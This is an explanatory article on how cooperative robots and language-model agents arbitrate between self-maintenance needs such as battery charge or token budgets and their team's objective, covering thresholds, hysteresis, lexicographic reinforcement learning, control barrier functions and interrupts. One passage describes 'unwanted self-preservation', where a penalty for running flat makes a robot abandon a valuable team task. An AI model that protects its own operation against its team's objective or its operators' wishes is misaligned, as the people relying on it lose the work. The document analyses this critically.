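# When an agent's self-maintenance needs compete with its team's shared objective

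## What are an agent's maintenance needs, and when do they really conflict with the team's task?

Robots and software agents that work without constant supervision have to keep themselves in working order. A delivery robot must recharge, a drone must keep its rotors intact, and a program built on a language model must stay within the number of tokens (the short pieces of text the model reads and writes) its operator will pay for. A *maintenance need* is a condition that an agent must keep meeting to go on working. A *maintenance drive* is whatever in the agent's design makes it act on that need. The drive may be a rule such as "return at 20 per cent battery", a constraint in the planning software, a term in a training reward or a written instruction.

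Many of these agents work in teams. A team has a *team objective*, the single measure of success that all its members should serve, such as parcels delivered, ground searched or software tests passed. An agent can't do that work while it is charging, so upkeep and task compete for its time. *Arbitration* is the procedure that decides which of the two the agent serves at a given moment. Quite often there is nothing to arbitrate, so it helps to check for a conflict before asking how good the procedure is.

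Maintenance needs vary a good deal. Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, calls a resource essential if an agent stops functioning when the resource drops below some threshold. Battery charge is essential in this sense, and a charger restores it fairly quickly. Wear builds up over months and only a repair reverses it, while a token budget may never refill.

Some needs also have an upper limit. *Homeostasis*, a term from biology, means keeping an internal quantity, such as temperature, within a target range. Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018), in *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots*, put a small robot's charging station inside a hot zone, so that every visit to the charger risked overheating. The controller had to trade one need against the other even with no teammates involved. Volkmer and Alsabah (2022), in *Group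 Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*, model each need as a leaky tank whose level falls at every time step, and the agent acts to bring it back to a set level. Their simulated agents have a tank for belonging to a group as well as one for food, and giving food to a neighbour refills the belonging tank. An agent doesn't stop working for lack of company, so belonging is not a maintenance need, but the example shows that an internal drive can also pull an agent towards its group.

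### From Grey Walter's tortoises to the cycle of work and refuelling

In 1949, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built two robot "tortoises" in Bristol, Elmer and Elsie, that were supposed to recharge themselves. Each used a photocell and two vacuum tubes to steer towards moderate light and away from bright light. Holland explains in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) that the maintenance drive was a quirk of the circuit. As the battery ran down, the amplifier weakened, and a lamp that had repelled the freshly charged tortoise no longer did. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger inside a hutch. A tortoise low on charge would drive in, the charger would hold it still until the battery was full, and then the lamp would repel it again.

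The scheme was sound in principle, but Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked. Walter expected most tortoises, left alone, to "perish by the wayside". At some point the lamp set fire to the hutch, and the replacement hutch never had a charger. An exhibition text from the 1950s describes Elmer and Elsie jostling to get into the only hutch. If the account is right, this may be the earliest case of robots competing for a charger. Holland distrusts it because the tortoises were carrying candles to trace their paths for the camera, and the candlelight probably attracted them to each other.

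The tortoises had no job to do, so recharging did not interfere with any task. In 1962 the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a robot that did have a job, the Fungus Eater. It lives on a distant planet, where it collects uranium ore for its owners and eats fungi for fuel, and it cannot do both at once. Toda, as Wawerla retells it, gave ore an "absolute" utility and fungus only an "induced" one, because fungus is useful only for the ore the robot can collect after eating it. Philosophers make the same distinction between *terminal value*, what a thing is worth to the agent in itself, and *instrumental value*, what it is worth only because it helps to reach something else. A charged robot normally has instrumental value to its team because of the work it will do, so a full battery is worth nothing if no work remains.

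Toda's robot could store unlimited fuel, which is unrealistic. It could gather every fungus on the planet first and then collect only ore, so it had to decide between them only once. A real battery fills up, so a robot that runs on one has to make that decision again every few hours.

McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, gave this recurring decision its usual form, a cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling. According to Wawerla, they plotted the cycle in a space whose axes are the robot's internal quantities, in the simplest case its energy and the money it has earned. The space has lethal limits that the robot must not cross, so a cycle that drifts towards one cannot go on for long. To choose between work and fuel, their robots multiplied a cue by a deficit for each option. The cue is the strength of the current sensor reading,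 such as the brightness of the light over the charger, and the deficit is how far the robot has fallen short. If the product for work is larger, the robot works, and otherwise it refuels.

Under this rule, a robot could run out of power without ever setting off to look for a charger, because the cue is zero when the charger is out of sight, and zero times any deficit is zero. Spier's remedy was an "ambient cue", a small constant that represents the assumption that a charger exists somewhere. Wawerla also points out that the cycle has no step for travelling back from the charger to work, although the robot neither works nor charges on the way. In a team, that omission would be serious, because the others have to do without the robot during both journeys as well as while it charges.

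Work and upkeep need not compete. In an arena that Luc Steels built in Brussels in collaboration with McFarland, lamp boxes shared a fixed energy supply with the chargers. A robot's work was to bump into the boxes, which reduced the energy they used for a while and left more for the robot. A rover that charges from sunlight as it drives has a similar advantage.

### What is a recharged robot worth?

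Toda's scheme gave the robot no reason to hurry, because a kilogram of ore collected today counted as much as one collected tomorrow after a long sleep. The usual fix is *discounting*, which multiplies a reward's value by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 for each time step of delay. With $\beta$ at 0.99 per minute, a point earned 40 minutes from now counts as about 0.67 points now.

Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, used discounting to work out whether and when a robot should recharge. They assume the robot's owner wants to maximize total discounted reward and does not care how long the robot lasts, which they see as a key difference between the purposes of robots and animals. In their model, a robot should stop working either when it has just enough charge to reach the charger or when it has none left. Stopping with more charge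 than the trip requires delays work that will be worth less later, and stopping with too little for the trip but more than zero strands the robot with charge it could have used for work.

Choosing between the two levels takes a short calculation. Let $R_0$ be the reward from the first period of work and $T$ the length of a full cycle of working, travelling and charging. A robot that recharges for ever earns

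$$R_0 + \beta^{T}R_0 + \beta^{2T}R_0 + \dots = \frac{R_0}{1-\beta^{T}}.$$

A robot that works until it is flat earns $R_0 + R_+$, where $R_+$ is the bonus from spending the travel charge on work. Subtracting $R_0$ from both sides, recharging pays when

$$R_0\,\frac{\beta^{T}}{1-\beta^{T}} > R_+ .$$

The left side is everything the robot would earn after its first period of work, and the right side is what it could earn now by giving that up. If rewards lose half their value over one cycle, the left side equals $R_0$, and recharging is better unless the trip to the charger takes about as much charge as the work does. If they lose nine tenths, the left side is a ninth of $R_0$, and a long trip can make it better to work until the battery is flat. Wawerla and Vaughan give rescue missions as an example of work that might be this urgent. They also admit that the infinite sum slightly overstates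 the value of recharging, since no robot lasts for ever.

The same analysis gives a reason not to top up by habit. If the robot has to do a job only once, it can be best to leave the charger before the battery is full, because past some point the delay from another minute of charging outweighs the benefit of the extra charge. How much charge is enough depends on the work, which a fixed target range does not take into account.

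### One reward for the whole team

An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its action in each situation. Designers can write the policy by hand or have the agent learn it. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much numerical *reward* as possible over time, usually discounting later rewards. Wawerla notes that learning to manage energy this way is risky, because a robot that explores what happens near an empty battery may run out of power and be unable to try again.

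The standard model for teams is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes what happens at each step. All agents choose actions simultaneously, each using only what it can observe locally. The actions change the state of the world, then each agent receives a new observation and the team receives one joint reward. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy for each agent.

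Researchers now use the same model for teams of language-model agents. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) adopts it for fully cooperative settings. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) includes limits in the definition on how much text an agent can hold in its context and how long a single response may be. In *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025), where a planner, a writer, a coder and others share one job, part of the model's appeal is that designers must decide who may speak and "with what budget".

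In a Dec-POMDP, a robot's battery charge is part of the state, alongside its position and the progress of the task. There is no separate reward for the robot's own condition, so charge matters only insofar as it affects the team's future reward. An apparent conflict between a robot's upkeep and its team's task is therefore a tradeoff between the team's reward now and its reward later. Partial observability makes this tradeoff hard to manage in practice, because a teammate that cannot observe the robot's charge cannot tell whether the robot needs to leave to recharge.

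### A robot low on charge in the middle of a joint task

Suppose a robot is partway through a joint task and 12 minutes from the only charger. It uses 1 unit of charge a minute, whether it is working or travelling. The task needs 6 more minutes and earns the team 100 points if the robot stays to the end, but nothing if the robot abandons it. The robot's *slack* is the charge it has beyond what it needs to reach a charger.

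With 20 units, the slack is 8. The robot can finish the task and still reach the charger with 2 units to spare, so the conflict is only apparent. If a maintenance drive sent the robot away at this point, the team would lose 100 points and gain nothing.

With 15 units the slack is 3, and finishing now strands the robot 3 minutes short of the charger. If nobody can fetch it, the best choice for the team depends on the value of the work the robot would have done after recharging. If that work is worth 80 points, the team gets more by having the robot stay and run flat, 100 points instead of 80, but if it is worth 120, the team does better if the robot leaves.

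A spare robot can change whether the first robot should stay. Suppose the future work is worth 120 points and a spare, which would otherwise stand idle, could do 90 points' worth of it. The team then loses only 30 points if it loses the first robot, so the first robot should stay. The same is true whenever the spare could do more than 20 points' worth of the work.

| Charge | Future work | Team total if the robot finishes first | Team total if it leaves at once |
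|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 80 points | 180 | 80 |
| 20 units | 120 points | 220 | 120 |
| 15 units | 80 points | 100 | 80 |
| 15 units | 120 points | 100 | 120 |
| 15 units | 120 points, of which a spare could do 90 | 190 | 120 |

A real conflict can arise only when the robot has at least 12 but less than 18 units of charge. With 18 or more, it can do the task and also reach the charger. With less than 12, it can no longer reach the charger, so it loses nothing by spending what is left on the task. Between those limits the team has to give something up, though one option may still be plainly better than the other.

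Delay also lowers the value of future work, so the table gives the points for that work after discounting them to the present. Suppose the robot needs 12 minutes to reach the charger, 16 to charge and 12 to return, after which it can do work worth 120 points. At a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, those points are worth about 80 now. The 100 points for the present task, which are 6 minutes away, are worth about 94, so the robot should stay.

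A real robot would not know all these numbers. With 20 units it has a margin of 2 minutes, and the task might overrun. If the chance of an overrun long enough to strand the robot is one in four, and its future work is worth 120 points, finishing first has an expected loss of 30 points. That is still far less than the 100 points it would lose by leaving.

The same arithmetic applies to software. A language-model agent with 15,000 tokens left might need 6,000 to finish a piece of code and 12,000 to write a handover that would let a successor continue the rest of the project, so it can't do both. The handover corresponds to the trip to the charger.

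So far the robot's only aim has been the team's. In *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?*, Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025) study teams whose members also have objectives of their own. They compare the team optimum, the combination of choices that is best for the team, with a Nash equilibrium, in which no member can do better for itself by changing only its own choice. One of their examples of a gap between the two is a wireless network in which members must use extra energy to help transmit other members' data.

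A maintenance drive can open the same gap. Suppose a designer, worried about stranded robots, subtracts 50 points from the robot's own score whenever it runs flat. With 15 units and future work worth 80, staying is worth 100 to the team but only 50 to the robot, while leaving is worth 80 to both. The robot leaves, and the team is 20 points worse off. The designer has given the battery a little terminal value, which causes a mild case of *unwanted self-preservation*. This means protecting one's own operation where doing so no longer serves the team objective or goes against the designers' or operators' wishes.

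Removing the penalty does not guarantee the best result either. Xu and colleagues point out that even when all members have identical preferences, an equilibrium can fall short of the team optimum. Suppose two robots have 20 units of charge each, and a task needs both of them. If one heads for the charger, the other cannot complete the task alone and may as well go too. Once both have left, neither can raise the team's total by turning back on its own, even though both had enough charge to finish.

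## How do fixed priorities and hard energy limits settle the conflict?

To find the best choice for the team in these examples, the robot had to know how long the task would take, what its own later work was worth and whether a spare robot was available. Few designers can count on a robot knowing all that, so many set a rule in advance that puts recharging ahead of the task under stated conditions. Such rules take little computation and are easy to check, but they don't account for the task's value. A robot that follows one behaves the same way whether the task is worth 1 point or 1,000.

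### Battery thresholds

The simplest rule is for the robot to recharge when its battery falls to a threshold, *x*. This requires only a battery gauge, and swarm robots such as the Jasmine have used voltage thresholds this way. How well the rule works depends on *x*. The table applies four thresholds to the robot with 15 units of charge, 12 minutes from the charger and 6 minutes from finishing a task worth 100 points. Its later work is worth 80 or 120 points if it leaves at once, and about 1 per cent less for each minute of delay.

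| Threshold *x* | What the robot does | Team total if later work is worth 80 | Team total if later work is worth 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units | Leaves at once and reaches the charger | 80 | 120 |
| 13 units | Works for 2 minutes, then leaves and reaches the charger | 78 | 118 |
| 10 units | Works for 5 minutes, then leaves and stops 2 minutes short of the charger | 0 | 0 |
| 5 units | Finishes the task but can no longer reach the charger | 100 | 100 |

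Thresholds between 9 and 12 units are the worst, because the robot abandons the task and still fails to reach the charger. A designer can avoid them by making *x* large enough for the longest trip the robot might face. *Flexible latching* (Rohlfshagen and Bryson, 2010) calculates this threshold for simulated animals that have to find food and water. Their longest trip takes 212 time steps at 0.1 units of energy a step, so the threshold must be at least 21.2 units. An animal with several vital needs requires a higher threshold for each, since it may have to meet the others first.

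A threshold that is safe everywhere is too cautious in most places. Suppose the robot's working area extends to 18 minutes from the charger, so *x* must be at least 18. A robot with 20 units that is only 12 minutes away will then stop work after 2 minutes and lose the team 100 points, although it had enough charge to finish the task and get back. A threshold on slack instead of charge would prevent this, but the robot would need to know where it is and how much energy the trip back will take.

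### Dithering between two needs

A single threshold also makes a robot leave the charger too early. If it starts charging when its charge falls below *x* and stops as soon as it is back at *x*, it leaves with almost no reserve and must soon return. A robot with two such needs can spend all its time going from one to the other. Rohlfshagen and Bryson call this rapid switching between goals *dithering*. It is wasteful because the robot must travel after every switch before it can do anything useful. Volkmer and Alsabah describe the same problem in their model of agents with several leaking tanks and call it "motive fluttering".

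Rohlfshagen and Bryson measured how much damage dithering does. Their simulated animals, five to a run, had to eat and drink to stay alive. When neither need was pressing, they could groom one another, and when they didn't need to groom either, they explored. Eating and drinking ranked highest, but Rohlfshagen and Bryson point out that low-ranked activities are usually "the ones that define and justify the agent's mission". For example, an office robot may exist to make tea, but it has to keep its battery charged to do so.

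With one threshold, an animal left its food with at most 0.9 units to spare, enough for nine time steps. In runs of 5,000 steps, the animals spent an average of 443 steps eating and 443 drinking. They spent the rest of their time finding food and water and travelling between them, and never groomed or explored.

The solution is to use separate thresholds for starting and stopping. An animal that begins to eat when its energy falls below 200 units might continue until it reaches 300. Rohlfshagen and Bryson call this a latch, and engineers know it as *hysteresis*. A gap of 10 units between the thresholds made no difference to grooming or exploring. With a gap of 50, the animals groomed for 454 steps and explored for 1,414, and with a gap of 100, they groomed for 468 and explored for 2,037. The order of priorities stayed the same throughout, and changing only when the animals stopped eating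 and drinking left them half of their time for everything else.

If the gap is too large, the animal may never fill up completely and so never get to its other activities. A robot that charges until its battery is full also keeps the charger from its teammates for longer. Interruptions make things worse, because under a strict latch an animal that loses its food source when it is nearly full will look for another to get the last few units. When the gap was 100 and the animal was interrupted five times each time it tried to satisfy a need, grooming fell to a single step and exploring to none.

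Rohlfshagen and Bryson addressed this by letting an interruption cancel the latch. An animal interrupted with its energy already above the lower threshold counted the need as satisfied and moved on. Grooming then recovered to 474 steps and exploring to 1,222, even with five interruptions. A robot whose charger fails when its battery is at 90 per cent would likewise go back to work instead of looking for another charger.

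*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves a general result about such gaps. It applies to a system that switches from one mode to another when a score passes the top of a band, and back when the score passes the bottom. If the score can change only so fast, crossing the band takes time, which guarantees a minimum interval between switches. A robot that uses 1 unit a minute and has a gap of 30 units between its thresholds will always have at least half an hour away from the charger. This doesn't help the robot with 15 units, which has only one decision to make, but it matters a great deal to a team whose members recharge several times a day.

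### Needs in a fixed order

A robot that has to watch its battery, avoid collisions and help its teammates needs to know which of these comes first. In work with Ramviyas Parasuraman, Yang (2020), in *Hierarchical Needs Based Self-Adaptive Framework For Cooperative Multi-Robot System*, adapted the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs for this purpose. The robot's needs have five levels:

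1. safety, such as avoiding collisions
2. basic needs, including energy and time
3. capability, meaning whether the robot can do what the task requires
4. teamwork, meaning what the group gains and what cooperation costs
5. learning, by which the robot improves itself

Each level in the hierarchy of needs must be met before the one above it, so a robot low on charge must recharge before it considers its team's needs. Maslow put physical needs such as food below safety. Yang swapped the two so that a robot will not cause a collision on its way to the charger.

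Yang and Parasuraman (2023), in *A Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Decision-Making for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, turned the hierarchy into formulas. The basic need of an agent, for example, is

$$N_b=\sum_i B_i\,P(B_i \mid X, T, N_s),$$

where $B_i$ is the utility of a feature such as charge, $X$ is what the agent perceives and what others have told it, $T$ is its task and $N_s$ is its safety need. The other levels have the same form, each depending on the level beneath. Since $T$ and $X$ appear in the formula, a designer could make the energy need smaller when the task is urgent or a spare is available. Once the need is unmet, though, the order is fixed and nothing at the team level can override it.

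The same paper calls one agent a friend of another if its presence reduces the other's needs, and an adversary if its presence increases them. By this definition, even an obstacle is an adversary, because going around it takes energy. A teammate that occupies the only charger is also an adversary, even though both robots serve the same objective.

In the 2020 framework, robots negotiate when their plans conflict. They exchange messages until all have the same information, and then each makes a plan. If two plans conflict, for example because both robots claim the same position, the robots sort themselves into a queue by one criterion, such as remaining charge. If the conflict persists, they sort the queue by another criterion, and so on until all agree. They do this three times, once each to choose a task, a position around it and a route.

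Yang tested the framework in a simulation with 20 robots and 3 tasks. The robots started with an average charge of 90 per cent, and each movement step used 0.1 per cent of a full battery. Four versions of the queue put the robots with either the most or the least charge first, with or without regard to the priority of their tasks. In ten trials of each, the version that sorted robots by task priority and then put those with the least charge first did best. A robot low on charge could pick the nearest position to save energy. But negotiation took almost a third of all the energy the robots used, and conflicts rose rapidly as Yang increased the numbers of robots and tasks.

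We can learn little from these results about how a robot should choose between its battery and its team. The simulation covered only the lowest three levels, so energy never competed with the team level, and Yang describes no recharging in it. Charge determined which robot got which position. Using a ranking this way is helpful and can sometimes prevent the conflict between battery and team. Suppose the joint task has two positions, 12 and 9 minutes from the charger. If the robot with 15 units gets the nearer position from the start, its slack is 6 instead of 3, which is just enough to finish the task and reach the charger.

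If the robot is already in the farther position, it must leave to charge under the ranking. When it leaves depends on how the designer defines a satisfied energy need. If the need is satisfied as long as the robot can still reach the charger, it works for 3 minutes and then goes. If it must also have enough charge to finish what it is doing, it goes at once. Whether its later work is worth 80 points or 120 makes no difference in either case.

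### Ranked rewards for learning agents

Designers of learning agents can rank rewards in a similar way. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes how to train an agent to maximize one reward signal, then to maximize a second without giving up any of the first, and so on. The method is named after dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters are the same. The paper's introductory example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which rank a robot's protection of its own existence last. A rule that always sends a robot to the charger when it must choose between charge and task ranks self-maintenance near the top instead.

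In the simplest of their algorithms, the agent estimates a value $Q_1(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in situation $s$. This is the total discounted amount of the first reward that it can expect after taking the action. It keeps every action whose value is within a small tolerance $\tau$ of the best:

$$Q_1(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_{a'}Q_1(s,a')-\tau .$$

The agent repeats the procedure on the remaining actions with the second reward, then with any further rewards. Skalse and colleagues proved that this converges to the right policy under certain conditions, one of which is that the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often. That would be risky for a robot with a real battery. The researchers state that the agent may be unsafe while it learns and that only the finished policy is safe.

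Suppose the first reward is for not running flat and the second is for the team's task. With no tolerance, the robot with 20 units and a one in four chance that an overrun strands it leaves at once, even though staying is much better for the team. A strict order would keep a robot at its charger permanently if every trip carried any risk of running flat.

Something like this happened in one of Skalse and colleagues' experiments, which placed an agent in a large grid with a goal and some unsafe squares. At each step, the agent had a one in ten chance of moving in a random direction. The algorithm above, combined with a neural network, was the safest method tested, but its agent collected no reward. Two other lexicographic algorithms, which adjust the policy directly, were about as safe as the main competing methods and earned the most reward, so ranking safety first doesn't necessarily prevent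 an agent from pursuing its goal.

A tolerance relaxes the priority order. If the robot treats differences of up to 0.3 in its chance of staying charged as unimportant, it will accept the one-in-four risk and finish the task. But small losses can add up over many decisions. Skalse and colleagues show that the total loss on the first reward can be as high as $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\tau$ is the tolerance and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, that is 100 times the tolerance on a single decision.

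Another way to relax the order is to cap the first reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues have studied this method, called *thresholded* lexicographic ordering, and *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also covers it. Once the first reward reaches a set level, the agent ignores any further gain in it and chooses by the next reward. A designer might require a 95 per cent chance of reaching the charger and have the robot choose by the task reward once that is met. The robot with 20 units has a 75 per cent chance if it stays, so it would still leave under that threshold but would stay if the threshold were 70 per cent.

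With 15 units, a robot that finishes the task is certain not to reach the charger, and no threshold above zero allows that. A ranking can settle a choice between a small risk and a large gain when the risk is within the tolerance or threshold, but it provides no way to weigh the certain loss of the robot against what the team gains.

### Survival as a constraint

Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, make survival a condition that the robot's movements must satisfy at every moment. They begin with the command $\hat u$ that the task alone would call for, typically a speed and direction. The controller then finds the command closest to it that keeps the charge $E$ between a floor and a ceiling:

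$$u^{*}=\arg\min_{u}\;\lVert u-\hat u\rVert^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_{\min}\le E\le E_{\mathrm{chg}} .$$

When the battery has ample charge, the two commands are the same and the robot does its task. As the charge approaches the minimum, the condition forces the robot towards a charger. Notomista and Egerstedt call this *persistification*, because a task that would otherwise end when the battery ran out can continue indefinitely.

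The condition concerns the charge at all future times, but the robot has to choose a command now. A *control barrier function* turns this condition into a constraint on the current command, as *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) explains.

The designer first chooses a function $h$ that is zero or more whenever the robot is safe and negative when it is not. For a robot that must be able to get back to a charger, a natural choice is

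$$h=E-E_{\min}-\rho(p),$$

where $\rho(p)$ is the energy the robot would use to reach a charger from its position $p$. With $E_{\min}$ set to zero, $h$ is exactly the robot's slack.

The controller then limits how fast $h$ may fall. Writing $\dot h$ for its rate of change, the robot may use only commands for which

$$\dot h\;\ge\;-\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Far from the danger line, $h$ can fall quickly. On the line itself it cannot fall at all, so the robot never crosses. In the simplest case, $\alpha(h)=ah$ for some constant $a$, and $h$ can then shrink no faster than $h(0)e^{-at}$, which never reaches zero.

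Finally, the controller looks for the command closest to $\hat u$ that meets this condition. For most robots, $\dot h$ depends linearly on the command, which makes the problem easy to solve many times a second. Ames and colleagues' controller, used to keep a modified Segway from falling over, took an average of 0.4 milliseconds on a small onboard computer.

The robot with 15 units has $h=3$. While it stays at its task, it uses 1 unit a minute and $h$ falls at the same rate, which the condition allows as long as $ah\ge 1$. If $a$ is 1 per minute, the robot can work for 2 minutes, until $h$ reaches 1, and must then start moving towards the charger. If $a$ is 10, it can work for 2.9 minutes. The larger $a$ is, the closer it gets to using the full 3 minutes. Once it is driving straight to the charger, $h$ stops falling, because the charge in the battery and the charge needed for the trip fall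 at the same rate.

The robot arrives safely, but the result is poor for the team. The task needed 6 minutes, but the robot worked on it for only about 3, so it earns nothing. The later work also starts 3 minutes late, which reduces its value from 80 to about 78 points, or from 120 to about 116. If the robot was going to leave anyway, it should have left at once, as it would have under a crude threshold of 16 units. The constraint depends only on the present state, which is still safe at 15 units, so it let the robot stay.

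Notomista and Egerstedt acknowledge this limitation, writing that working moment by moment "prevents the robots from planning their charging strategy". They were concerned that a robot would leave the charger too early, a problem much like the dithering of Rohlfshagen and Bryson's animals. They added a second condition that drives the charge towards full, and gave it more weight while the robot is charging than while it is working, so a robot that has started charging tends to continue. In simulation, a robot with this extra condition visited the charging areas less often and departed less from its task than a robot with the energy limits alone.

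They tested the complete controller on the Robotarium, a remotely programmable testbed of small wheeled robots. Seven robots spread out to monitor a 4.5 by 3.5 metre area with wireless chargers along one edge. Every robot's measured charge stayed between the minimum and maximum limits throughout. Surveillance got worse whenever robots left to charge and improved when all seven were free to take up their positions.

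### Robots that would rather do nothing

A year earlier, Notomista and Egerstedt (2018), in *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems*, had gone a step further and made the task itself a constraint. The idea came from ecology, where studies have found that an animal's behaviour depends strongly on the constraints of its environment. In this "robot-ecological" formulation, a robot's only goal is to use as little effort as possible, and it moves only because certain conditions oblige it to. In outline, it solves

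$$\min_{u,\delta}\;\lVert u\rVert^{2}+\delta^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_{\mathrm{surv}}(x,u)\ge 0,\qquad c_{\mathrm{task}}(x,u)\ge-\delta .$$

Here $x$ is the robot's state, $c_{\mathrm{surv}}$ is the survival condition and $c_{\mathrm{task}}$ is the condition that it makes progress on its task. The variable $\delta$ lets the robot fall short on the task, with a penalty of $\delta^2$. Mathematicians usually call this a slack variable, which is unrelated to slack in the sense of spare charge. The survival condition has no such variable, so if the robot cannot meet both conditions, it falls short on the task. A later version in Ames and colleagues' survey multiplies the penalty by an adjustable weight. A larger weight makes the robot pursue the task harder, but even a very large one will not make it break the energy limit.

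The Robotarium experiment for this version used six robots that had to cover a rectangular area while two more drove around as moving obstacles. Each of the six had its own charging station, so they never competed for one. Because time on the testbed is limited, Notomista and Egerstedt simulated the batteries and made them drain quickly enough for each robot to complete two charging cycles. All six kept their charge above the minimum.

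The change makes little difference for the robot with 15 units. It works for up to 3 minutes and then leaves because it reaches the same hard limit as before.

### Should survival always come first?

The case for a hard limit is strongest on long missions. Notomista and Egerstedt argue that a controller designed to get the best possible result depends on an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings, and that over months in the field the model is bound to be wrong somewhere. Controllers that weigh energy against the task also need careful tuning, or the robots may sacrifice their survival for a short-term gain. A hard limit avoids this weighing. It also suits work that never ends. If a robot can watch an area for years, the work it could still do is worth far more than any single task, so recharging is nearly always right.

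The other attraction is that safety can be proved. Ames and colleagues show that, for a broad class of systems, any controller that obeys the barrier condition keeps the robot within the safe set. They also show that the condition is no stricter than necessary. If any controller can keep the robot safe, then $h$ meets the requirements for a barrier function. The condition also drives the robot back into the safe set if it strays outside, so small errors need not cause failure. When someone kicked the Segway, it stayed upright with the barrier and fell over without it.

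Such a proof holds only if its assumptions about the battery and the terrain do. To be safe, the 2019 persistification controller assumes that the battery always drains as fast as it would with the motors at full power. The promise of recovery also fails when slack is already negative. A robot with 11 units that is 12 minutes from the charger has a slack of −1 that it cannot raise. Driving to the charger only keeps the slack from falling further. If a survival rule still sends the robot there, the team also loses the 100 points.

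The more serious objection is that a hard limit rules out a worthwhile sacrifice. With 15 units and later work worth 80 points, the team gets 100 points if the robot stays and about 78 if it obeys the limit. When a spare can do 90 of the 120 points' worth of later work, the team gets 190 points if the robot stays and about 116 if it obeys. The Robotarium experiments could not show this problem because covering an area has no end, so a robot that stays charged can always contribute again, and no single task was worth losing a robot for. They show that the limit holds in practice, but not whether it was best for the team.

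Defenders of hard limits can reply that the limits can be combined with a planner. Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame (2023), in *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions*, built an energy limit that works underneath any path planner, and tested it in simulation and on a wheeled rover. The planner keeps updating a route back to the charger as the robot explores, and the barrier function ensures the robot has enough energy for that route, which may be much longer than a straight line. Many planners take energy into account, but Fouad and colleagues point out that they typically offer no guarantees. The barrier function provides one as long as obstacles don't move. A planner that also accounted for how long tasks take would calculate that 3 units of slack are not enough for 6 minutes of work. It would then send the robot away at once, or would have given the job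 to another robot from the start.

A planner could also lower the energy floor, $E_{\min}$. Suppose a designer has set it at 3 units so that robots always reach the charger with some energy in reserve. A robot that has 20 units and is 12 minutes from the charger can then work for only 5 of the 6 minutes its task needs. Lowering the floor to 2 units for this one trip lets the robot finish the task, which earns the team 100 points, and still reach the charger. With 15 units, however, the robot couldn't finish the task and return even if the floor were zero, so the planner would have to suspend the requirement to reach the charger. Before doing that, it would need to know what the task is worth, what the robot would do later and whether a spare could replace it, which is information the fixed rule was meant to make unnecessary.

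## How do interrupts work in hierarchical reinforcement learning, and what do they cost the team?

A learning agent can estimate from experience the value of its task and the reward it could get after recharging, so its designer doesn't have to set these values in advance. *Hierarchical* reinforcement learning divides the agent's policy into levels. The upper level chooses whole activities, such as pushing a box to the loading bay or going to charge, and the lower level chooses the movements within each activity. An *interrupt* is a signal or rule that stops one activity early so that another can start.

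Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call such an activity an *option*. An option has three parts:

- an *initiation set*, the situations in which the agent may start it
- an inner policy, by which the agent chooses its movements while the option runs
- a *termination condition*, which gives the probability that the option ends in each situation

An option is a multi-step action, such as a robot docking with its battery charger. The robot may start this option whenever the charger is in sight, and the option ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. An option can also time out, so that a robot gives up on a blocked charger after a few minutes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks options as the most widely used way to model actions that last for many steps. It lists learned rules, thresholds and outside events as possible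 ways to end an option. A rule that ends an option when the battery falls below a set threshold is a fixed low-battery interrupt.

### When is it worth stopping halfway?

Without interrupts, an agent that has started an option follows it until the option's own termination condition is met. Sutton and colleagues let the agent reconsider at every step by comparing two values. $Q(s,o)$ is the total discounted reward it can expect in situation $s$ if it carries on with option $o$ to the end. $V(s)$ is what it can expect if it drops the option and chooses afresh with its usual upper-level policy. The agent interrupts the option whenever

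$$Q(s,o) < V(s).$$

Their *interruption theorem* guarantees that an agent with this rule does at least as well from every starting situation as one that always finishes its options. The agent does strictly better from any situation that could lead to an interrupt.

The proof starts with an agent that may interrupt only its first option and then follows its original policy without interrupting. Interrupting replaces $Q(s,o)$ with the larger $V(s)$, and not interrupting changes nothing, so one chance to interrupt can't lower the agent's expected return. The same argument applies to each later option, so an agent that may interrupt any option can't do worse either.

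The rule keeps the robot with 15 units at its 100-point task if its later work is worth 80 points, and sends it to the charger if that work is worth 120. A fixed interrupt at 16 units sends it to the charger in both cases, which loses the team 20 points in the first. Under a threshold of 10 units, the robot left too late to reach the charger. With accurate values, the rule would prevent this, because leaving is worth nothing if the robot can't reach the charger.

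Interrupts are most useful when the robot learns something new during a task. The robot with 20 units and a one in four chance of an overrun had an expected loss of 30 points if it finished the task regardless. If it can discover the overrun while it can still reach the charger, it can give up the 100-point task instead of later work worth 120 points, and its expected loss falls to 25 points.

Sutton and colleagues measured the gain from interrupts in a simulation where an agent had to cross an open area via seven landmarks. The agent had one option per landmark, which steered straight towards that landmark. When it ran each option to completion, the trip took 600 steps. With interrupts, it turned towards the next landmark before reaching the current one, and the trip took 474 steps. The shortest possible route took 425.

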